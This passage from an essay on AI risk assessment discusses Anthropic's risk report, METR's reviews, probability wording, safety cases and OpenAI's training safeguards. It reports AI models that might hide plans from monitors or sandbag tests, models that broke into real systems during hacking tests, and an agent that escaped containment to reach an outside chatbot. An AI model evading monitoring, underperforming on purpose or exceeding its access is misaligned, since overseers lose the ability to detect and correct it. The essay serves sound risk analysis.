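Most of the table depends on Claim 1, which is not listed in it. In Claim 1, Anthropic says that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. The evidence is that the models perform poorly when testers ask them to reason without writing the reasoning down, to keep relevant facts out of their written reasoning, to disguise their actions, or to misbehave only at well-chosen moments.

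If a model can't hide a plan, the absence of bad behaviour in tests and monitoring is evidence that it has none, because it would probably have revealed one. If it can, a clean record could come from either a harmless model or a deceptive one, and monitoring would also be less likely to stop the deceptive one. Both the estimated chance of misalignment and the share of risk left unmitigated would then be higher.

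Some invented figures give an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned without anyone knowing, and that safeguards would let through 10% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.2% of what the misaligned model would do unopposed. If the model can hide its intentions, the two figures might be 10% and 80%, which gives 8%, or 40 times as much. An assessor who is 95% confident in Claim 1 should combine the two cases:

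0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.59%

About two-thirds of this total comes from the one-in-20 chance that Claim 1 is wrong. More work on the other claims would do little to reduce the total.

Claim 5 depends on Claim 1 in the same way. Anthropic argues that a model would need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would happen where the company is watching, and that the company would notice at least one. If each of ten attempts has an independent 30% chance of detection, the company has a 97% chance of catching at least one. If a secretive model can lower the chance of detection to 2% per attempt, the company's chance of catching at least one falls to 18%. Mowshowitz adds that catching an attempt helps only if staff recognise it as a warning, and they might mistake it for the minor misbehaviour they already tolerate.

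Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 did. The first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This matters because the evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests, and a model that could tell it was being tested might perform badly on purpose. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but does not put much weight on the evidence for it, and complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes such objections without changing its conclusions.

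### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage by its models "very low". In August, it rated that category's successor, misalignment in high-stakes settings, "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

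Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

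These incidents are weak evidence of covert capability, because the models had been told that their targets were simulated and had no obvious reason to hide anything. They are stronger evidence against the assumption that Anthropic would notice a problem. The company rated the risk "very low" in February 2026 without knowing that one of its models had broken into a real system in January, in the fourth incident.

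Anthropic still thought its claims implied a "very low" risk from the routes it had covered, but it chose "low" because of "increased uncertainty". The change therefore reflects less confidence in the argument rather than a higher central estimate of the harm. That is a reasonable response to the incidents, though a reader who sees only the two ratings cannot tell whether the estimate or the confidence changed. Anthropic could have shown this by rating the risk and its confidence separately.

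The higher rating also follows from Anthropic's own claims. The total risk cannot be lower than any of its parts, and, as Mowshowitz points out, the company had already rated one part, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They used only the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the text can find gaps in its reasoning, but not an incident that the company has overlooked. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts while assembling material to share with METR.

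### A survey of 16 employees

A conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is poor. In another part of the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

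Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

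An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have had to choose the same answer. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short. METR recommended a larger sample, which would not have solved this problem. It also suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

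METR found other weaknesses:

- The survey's opening line described it as a main input for "ruling out" the higher threshold, which may have encouraged people to do so.
- Five employees at first gave answers higher than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but not the employees who had given the reassuring answer.
- Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.
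- Ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. If AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR had seen summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It expected the company to correct the statement about the participants, so it dropped that criticism from the updated review.

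METR agreed with the conclusion because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Its review therefore gives separate ratings for the clarity of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and its agreement with each claim. Someone who read only that METR "agreed" would have missed the most useful finding, that the same argument might fail for a more capable model with no record of public use.

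### What people understand by "low" and "unlikely"

Even a well-supported verbal rating can mislead, because readers attach different numbers to the same word. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office for national intelligence estimates, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what this meant and was startled to hear odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

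Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, later adopted a similar scale:

| Kent's term | Probability | IPCC's term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
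| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |

Defining probability terms in a table is not enough. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports were meant to convey. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely", even when they could consult the panel's table. They did better when the sentence itself gave the range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 across 24 countries and 17 languages.

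Reading "very unlikely" in a risk assessment as something like 25% makes people more careful, but it also blurs the difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a release decision may depend on that difference.

The confusion grows when an argument combines several ratings. Suppose one reader takes a "very low" chance of misalignment to mean 1% and a "somewhat low" unmitigated share to mean 10%, while another takes them to mean 5% and 40%. The first reader's product is 0.1% and the second's is 2%, a 20-fold difference, even though both accept the same written ratings.

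The hospital can follow Budescu's advice by writing "reviewers are likely (about 80%) to catch at least 83% of errors". Developers assessing catastrophes need a different scale, because the ones above have too few terms for small probabilities. The IPCC also uses "exceptionally unlikely" for probabilities below 1%, but that covers both one in 200 and one in a million. A developer could make each of its lowest ratings span a factor of ten, so that "very low", for example, means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. If it cannot honestly choose between such ranges, it should say so, because a rating of "very low" would imply that it had chosen one.

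### The Nimrod safety case

A clear, well-structured document does not help if nobody uses it to look for danger. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger present in the design for decades.

In the years before the accident, the Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, compiled a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent inquiry, considered it the best opportunity to find the flaw. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

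BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task. The ministry's project team did not read the documents carefully enough to notice, and QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, raised no effective objection. The safety case had a list of hazards, a method for classifying them and signatures at the end, but people accepted its main claim while most of the claims supporting it were unfinished.

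Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having the people who operate the equipment write them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would not start by assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered the idea and rejected it. Feakins and colleagues call the Nimrod kind of failure "paper safety", and think that AI developers risk repeating it if they write their arguments only after a model is finished.

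### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that even careful people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather have safety engineers try to show that the system is *unsafe*, since they are then more likely to find its faults. She also found little evidence, beyond opinions and individual examples, that safety cases make systems safer.

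Defenders reply that authors can build the search for faults into the case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, propose that authors list every reason for doubting a claim and gain confidence only as they remove those doubts. They look for reasons why the claim might be false, why the evidence might be unreliable, and why the claim might be false even if the evidence is sound. For the hospital's claim about its reviewers, the doubts might be:

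- Night staff catch fewer errors. *Not removed.*
- The people marking the trial counted some errors as caught when they were not. *Removed: a second person checked the marking.*
- Planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. *Not removed.*

The hospital would find it hard to present the claim as established when only one of the three doubts has been removed. The method still depends on authors listing the awkward doubts, and an author who wants approval may list only the easy ones.

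Leveson's alternative also has limits. A hazard analysis lists ways a system could fail, but someone must still decide whether the organisation has dealt with them well enough. That decision needs reasons, which would look much like a safety case if written down. The two sides disagree less about what engineers should do than about who should do it and in what order. Leveson's objection is strongest when whoever writes the safety case also benefits from approval, as an AI developer does. Her point about the lack of evidence is also hard to answer, because nobody has run a large trial comparing similar projects with and without safety cases.

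Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism of safety cases for AI. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people think less clearly, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a good defence of the method, but they also say that AI developers do not yet use it that way.

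### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI has adopted an idea that partly answers Leveson. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

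卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it, estimate the risk independently, and set out both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the company must start a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

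These rules would have helped with the Nimrod, because a dissenter would have had to read the document and would almost certainly have noticed that most of the hazards were unresolved. Applying the rules to training also partly answers the complaint that AI developers start too late. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and the quality of a dissent report depends on how much time and access its author gets.

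The guidelines ask for evidence on three safeguards: training that discourages bad behaviour, containment that limits what a model can reach, and monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company relies on them at different stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the statement, gives the details. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff start using the model for daily work, it leaves containment and can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then relies much more on alignment, along with filters and monitoring. After public release, it also investigates misuse that its filters did not stop.

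A safety case written during research would not justify release, because its strongest claim, that the model cannot reach anything important, stops being true as soon as staff begin to use it. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage, and may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

An incident on 20 September shows how much detail such a case needs. An agent in training found a gap in its containment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work. A case that said only that monitoring would catch an escape would have been correct, but it would have left out most of the delay, which came after detection.

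Under the September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. That rule would probably not have stopped this run sooner, because someone responded quickly. The November statement describes a more direct remedy. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job without waiting for a person to decide.

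## Why organisations choose numbers, words or both

A hospital group could reasonably use every form of assessment for the same drafting tool. A points score would help it decide which of its AI tools to examine first. Its insurer would want an expected cost, and its doctors would want the reasons for believing that tired reviewers catch 83% of errors. The best form depends mostly on conditions that an outsider can check: how many systems the organisation has to compare, whether past failures have left data, how new the harm is, who will read the result, what expertise is available, and how a written number could be used against the organisation in court.

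### Most rules leave the form open

Legal requirements only partly explain the choice between numbers and words. Measure 3.4 of the EU's code of practice requires developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk they identify. But the European Commission accepts a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or any other adequate format. Its examples run from the word "moderate" to a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros.

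A developer that describes a risk as "moderate" may satisfy Measure 3.4, but it must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. In effect, the code requires a written explanation but not a numerical estimate. However, developers must use "state-of-the-art" estimation methods, so a one-word estimate may no longer be enough if methods such as SaferAI's become reliable.

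NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* and IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, also allow quantitative, qualitative and mixed methods. Ziosi and colleagues note that IEC 31010 does not require a single value for each risk. By contrast, New York City's law on AI in hiring and promotion requires an independent auditor to measure bias between groups and the employer to publish the results. But the law sets no threshold for bias, as Piorkowski, Hind and Richards point out in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022), so an employer whose audit shows high bias can still comply by publishing the results.

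### Sorting hundreds of models at a bank

A large bank may run hundreds of statistical models for tasks such as pricing loans and detecting fraud, so it needs a quick way to decide which ones to examine closely. US banks long did this under SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

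Under the new guidance, a model's importance depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and the bank can measure it by, for example, the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement. Suppose one model prices $4 billion of mortgages, another prices $10 million of boat loans, and a third is used to detect money laundering. Portfolio size is enough to rank the first two, but it would put the third last because that model has no portfolio, although regulators generally consider models that help a bank meet legal requirements riskier than others.

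Organisations can also use numbers to test expert judgement. The Federal Reserve advises that when a model relies heavily on expert opinion, comparing its outputs with what later happened helps to show how good that opinion was.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and they expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, but the OCC said regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

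On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners with the systems that the April guidance left out. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general. The framework suggests classifying a system mainly by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people supervise it, and less by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance does not count simple rules-based software as a model, so a bank that examined only its "models" would miss this agent.

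None of the three factors has a natural unit, as portfolio size does, so a bank will probably have to describe its tiers in words. It may also choose another method, because the framework sets no new expectations for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

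### Pricing insurance when there are few claims

An insurer has to produce a number in the end, because it charges a premium that must cover expected claims, running costs and an allowance for uncertainty. A car insurer can estimate expected claims from millions of past accidents, but an insurer of AI systems has few cases to estimate from.

Suppose the hospital wants to insure its drafting tool. Assume that one in five serious harms leads to a claim and that the average claim costs £400,000. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the tool causes 1.5 serious harms a year, and the expected cost of claims is £120,000 a year. If they catch only 70%, the expected cost is £360,000. An insurer that cannot tell which figure is right may base its premium on the higher one, limit what it will pay, or refuse to insure the tool.

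Lawsuits provide some data. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978%, or nearly elevenfold, between 2021 and 2025. An insurer would also need to know how many companies used the technology and what the cases cost them. Fast growth also makes past averages misleading. If the number of lawsuits had risen from 10 to 108 over those five years, growing by the same percentage each year, the yearly average would be about 46, less than half the latest figure.

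American Banker adds that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover. An insurer that excludes a risk doesn't have to price it. Insurers can also cover something narrower that they can measure. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold policies that pay out when an AI system performs worse than its supplier promised. The hospital might buy one that pays if more than 1% of drafts contain a medication error, and the insurer could check that rate with a few thousand test drafts. The policy would not cover the hospital's largest uncertainty, the reviewers' catch rate.

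### Harms without a unit or a history

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment produces no total score. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry in 2021. A team that includes lawyers and technical staff discusses why a public body wants an algorithm, which data and methods it would use, and what staff would do with the results. The team then lists the fundamental rights at stake and judges how seriously the algorithm would infringe each one. It must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the aim justifies the infringement.

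Suppose a city wants to use an algorithm to select welfare recipients for fraud checks. The city expects to find 200 more cases of fraud a year, but investigators would also visit the homes of 1,500 innocent people. A points score would combine these effects using weights that somebody chose beforehand, probably with other programmes in mind. In a written assessment, the city has to explain why finding 200 cases of fraud justifies 1,500 visits to innocent people, and a resident or a court can dispute the explanation.

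The city still needs numbers to assess discrimination. If 1,200 of the 1,500 people belonged to an ethnic group that made up a tenth of welfare recipients, a discussion of discrimination would be nearly worthless without those figures. But the Dutch tax authority had shown the danger of relying on a score. Its system for rating the risk of errors and fraud in benefit claims treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and an official who saw only a high score could not tell that nationality had contributed to it.

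Ziosi and colleagues think that discrimination and other harms to human rights are hard to estimate, even in words. A rating of "high risk to equality" does not show who would suffer or why, so the Dutch method depends on the discussion behind the rating.

The risk of losing control of an advanced AI system is hard to estimate for a different reason. The resulting deaths could be counted, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no relevant historical data. Experts can still estimate a probability, but readers cannot check it against past cases. Readers have to judge the experts' reasons instead, so those reasons need to be written down.

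### Who reads the assessment and who can write it

Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus Numerical Probabilities*, found that people mostly preferred to express their own uncertainty in words but to receive other people's in numbers. Assessors who choose the form themselves may therefore use words when their readers would prefer numbers.

Readers' needs also depend on what they have to do. A hospital board with ten minutes to review 15 tools needs results it can compare quickly. A regulator deciding whether to trust a developer's safeguards needs to see the argument, because it cannot examine the developer's reasoning from a total score alone. The public may need both, since a patient might immediately understand "one or two serious harms a year" but also want to know why the hospital considers that acceptable.

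Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM compare a good assessment to a medical examination. A doctor asks how the patient feels and also takes a pulse, and either can lead to further questions or tests. Standard measurements allow comparisons between systems, while a description of how developers built a system can reveal problems that a fixed set of tests would miss.

An organisation that buys its AI may not have access to that description. If the hospital's supplier will not reveal how it trained the model, the hospital cannot write much about the training, but it can test 2,000 drafts. The developer knows how it built the model but cannot observe reviewers on every customer's wards.

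Expertise also limits the choice. A city with one data analyst can complete a questionnaire but would struggle to repeat SaferAI's expert elicitation. Written assessments can require just as much expertise, because somebody has to be able to challenge them. The Federal Reserve expects the people who challenge a bank's models to have relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. An organisation without such people may be better off with a short assessment that its own staff can criticise than with a long one from a consultant.

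### What a written number can cost in court

In 1973 an engineer at General Motors estimated in a memo that deaths in fuel fires cost about $2.40 per car, assuming 500 deaths a year, $200,000 per death and 41 million cars. In 1999 lawyers for people burned in one such fire used the memo against the company, and a Los Angeles jury awarded them $4.9 billion. A judge later reduced the award to about $1.2 billion.

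*Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (Viscusi, 2000) reports a study of almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They tended to award higher punitive damages when a company had compared the cost of a safety measure with the lives it would save. Awards were also higher when the company had put a higher value on life, although a higher value should lead it to buy more safety. A company's lawyers therefore have some reason to prefer that it assess risk in words rather than numbers.

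AI developers also worry that a numerical promise makes a violation easier to prove. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If a framework promises that attackers will get past the safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts, and a test finds 1.4%, the developer has clearly broken its promise. It would be much harder to show that the developer had broken a promise of "robust" safeguards.

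It is hard to know how often this keeps numbers out of AI companies' documents, because legal advice is usually confidential. Leaving out the number also protects a company only partly, since a memo that calls a danger "serious" can embarrass a company that did nothing about it. A British employer may even need figures to show, in its defence, that the cost of a safeguard was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

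### How little frontier developers quantify

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. The scale ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and vague commitments such as "we may consider" received lower scores than firm ones. They combined the scores by weighting each criterion by importance, and counted four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

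Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 33% for OpenAI and 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The results on quantification were particularly low:

| What a company could quantify | Result |
|---|---|
| The risk it will accept, as probability and severity combined | No company did; the highest score was 10% |
| The probability and severity of its risk scenarios | No company published them |
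| The level of ability or risk that triggers safeguards | 8 of 12 companies scored 10% or less |
| How well safeguards must prevent misuse | No company scored above 10% |
| How well security must prevent theft of the model | Only 2 companies scored above 0% |

Several companies put numbers on severity but not on likelihood. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept. OpenAI also had a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself, based on the AI making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

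Frontier developers compare only a few models at a time and have no record of AI catastrophes to count, so they understandably avoid giving probabilities for such events. The scores are consistent with this explanation. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to analyse and evaluate risk well.

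Developers have less reason to avoid numbers when assessing safeguards, because they can make thousands of attempts to get past a filter and count how many succeed. The success rate depends on the attackers' skill, so a rate of 1% in one test may be a poor guide to the rate against someone more determined. A developer could still specify the test, the attackers' resources and the success rate it will tolerate, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that did so.

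The scores in this comparison need some caution. It assessed only the frameworks, so a company got no credit for test results published elsewhere or strict limits set internally. It also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that is no longer in force. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. The criteria come from an earlier proposal for managing AI risk, whose lead author also co-wrote the comparison. Because that proposal favours explicit limits on probability and severity, the low scores are evidence that such limits are rare, but not that they would make anyone safer.

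The percentages also come from a scale that the researchers defined in words, in which "partially addressed" counts as 25% and "moderately addressed" as 50%. Averaging them has the same weakness as averaging points in a risk matrix, and the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on written commitments. The quotations and reasons they published for all 780 scores are more useful than the ranking.

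### Impressive numbers and flexible words

Some organisations may choose numbers because they impress people. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) found in *Show Me the Numbers* that people took a precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it was confident. An assessor who writes "1.47 serious harms a year" may therefore persuade a board more easily than one who writes "one or two" on the same evidence. The summary of the 1975 reactor study had a similar fault in its comparison to meteors. These examples show that numbers can get more trust than they deserve, but not how often organisations choose them for that reason.

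Reporting numbers also leaves an organisation more freedom than it appears to, because the organisation can choose which measure to use. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 ways to measure fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, 50 of the men and 20 of the women have the right qualifications, and a hiring tool selects exactly those 70 people. The tool makes no errors about either group, but it selects women at only 40% of the rate for men. A company could accurately publish either result, so it could choose the one that looked better.

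Words make it easier than numbers to reach a convenient answer. *Motivated Reasoning and Verbal vs. Numerical Probability Assessment* (Piercey, 2009) found, in an accounting setting, that people who wanted a particular conclusion were more biased when they assessed probability in words than in numbers. An assessor who hopes for approval can describe a 30% chance as "unlikely", but would find it harder to justify reporting it as 10%.

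Frontier safety frameworks use many words of this kind. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded them in cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. The timing suggests that xAI may have removed the thresholds because its model had exceeded them, though it may have had other reasons. Outsiders could notice the change only because the draft had been specific.

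A developer can also use vague wording honestly. If it does not know how often its safeguards will fail, inventing a rate would mislead readers. It can still state what it has measured, what it has not, and which result would make it stop.

### Matching the form to the conditions

Most organisations meet several of these conditions at once, and different conditions can favour different forms of assessment. A bank with 300 models may need scores to sort them and written assessments of the five that matter most. If one document has to serve everyone, its form should suit whoever makes the release decision, and material for other readers should go in an appendix.

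| Condition | Main form | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of systems to compare | Points score or tiers | Written reasons for moving a system up or down |
| Frequent, recorded failures | Probability estimate with a range | An explanation of why past cases resemble future use |
| A new kind of harm with no record | Documented assessment or safety case | Estimates for the parts that people can test |
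| A harm with no agreed unit, such as discrimination | Documented assessment | Counts of who would suffer it |
| A board comparing options | Points score to sort them; probability estimates where data exist | The assumption that matters most, in one sentence |
| An insurer setting a premium | Probability estimate of the expected cost | Written limits on what the policy covers |
| A regulator checking whether safeguards are adequate | Safety case | Test results and the level that would count as failure |
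| The public, including people at risk | Short documented assessment | Rounded numbers with the period they cover |
| No access to how the supplier built the system | Probability estimate from the buyer's own tests | The supplier's written answers, including what it refused to disclose |
| Little statistical expertise | Short documented assessment | Raw counts, such as 12 errors in 2,000 drafts |
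| A number that could become evidence in court | Documented assessment that includes the number | The reasons for accepting the risk and the safeguards considered |

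## What accepting residual risk requires

The hospital group can finish its assessment and still have no decision about the drafting tool. To accept the remaining risk, it should take these steps in order:

1. Verify that the safeguards work as assumed.
2. Estimate the risk again, using what the checks found.
3. Compare each risk with its acceptance criterion.
4. Combine the separate risks into an overall judgement.
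5. Weigh the benefits and the alternatives.
6. Have the risk owner sign.
7. Attach conditions.
8. Set an expiry date.
9. Name the events that reopen the decision.

An organisation may go through the first five steps several times, because a bad result usually leads to another safeguard and a new estimate.

### Checking safeguards before relying on them

Without clinical review, the tool would seriously harm about 15 patients a year instead of 1.5. The hospital therefore needs to check that doctors on the chosen wards review every draft, and that they do it about as well as in the trial. If they catch 90% of the errors in drafts they read but sign one draft in ten unread, they catch 81% of errors overall, which is below the 83% at which the tool and the staff do equal harm.

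Developers of advanced models also have to test their safeguards against people trying to defeat them. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's code of practice requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example when users disguise a forbidden request or retrain the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, staff decide how to measure each safeguard and set a minimum result. They might measure how much effort testers need to get past a filter, or how long the company takes to close a known gap.

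OpenAI used to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities on the model with its safeguards switched on, but it now calls that approach "flawed". A model that refuses every test question gets a reassuringly low score, even though someone who rewords the question might still get an answer.

The new estimate should replace the assumptions with the measured results. Under Measure 7.3 of the code, developers report each risk both with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. The hospital's equivalent is to report both 1.5 and 15, so that the managers can see how much depends on the reviewers.

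The hospital then compares each risk with the criterion set for it, after allowing for the safety margin. If a risk is too high, the hospital can add a safeguard, narrow the use or drop the project, but it should not relax the criterion to fit the result.

### How several low risks make a high total

Medication errors are only one of the tool's dangers. Suppose the hospital finds three others and estimates the serious harms from each at 50,000 summaries a year. It then adds a safeguard, a link that copies the patient's identity and pending tests straight from the hospital's records. The figures for the three new risks are illustrative:

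| Risk | Tool as first proposed | Tool with the records link | Staff without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine or dose | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Missing follow-up test | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Another patient's details in the summary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Summary delayed by a fault | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Total serious harms a year** | **4.0** | **2.6** | **3.5** |

If the hospital allowed two serious harms a year from each risk, the tool as first proposed would meet that limit for every risk. It would still cause more serious harms in total than the staff do, although it would cause fewer involving medication, the risk the hospital studied most carefully. The records link reduces the total to 2.6 a year.

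Expected harms can be added in this way even when the risks are connected, but probabilities can't be added to find the chance that at least one happens. On the UK government's scale, any risk below 5% gets the lowest likelihood score. Ten independent risks of 4% each would all get that score, yet the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. If all ten had a single cause and so happened together, the chance would be 4%. An assessor who doesn't know how the risks are connected can still report that the chance is between 4% (the largest single risk) and 40% (the sum).

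The records link reduces two of the hospital's risks, so one fault in it can undo both improvements. Summaries may then omit follow-up tests and contain another patient's details on the same day. The expected total includes this possibility if the estimates are right, but a manager who looks at each row separately would not see it.

One risk can also weaken the safeguards against another. OpenAI notes that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might bypass the company's technical controls, which could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce all the other risks. A "low" rating for help with biological weapons may therefore depend on the rating for cyberattacks. Adding up separately prepared ratings would not account for this dependence, so someone has to check which ratings assume that a shared safeguard keeps working.

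Risks add up across decisions too. If the hospital group accepted 40 tools, each expected to cause half a serious harm a year, it would have accepted an expected 20 serious harms a year without anyone approving that total. The board needs a running total of expected harms as well as the individual records.

### Harms that resist adding

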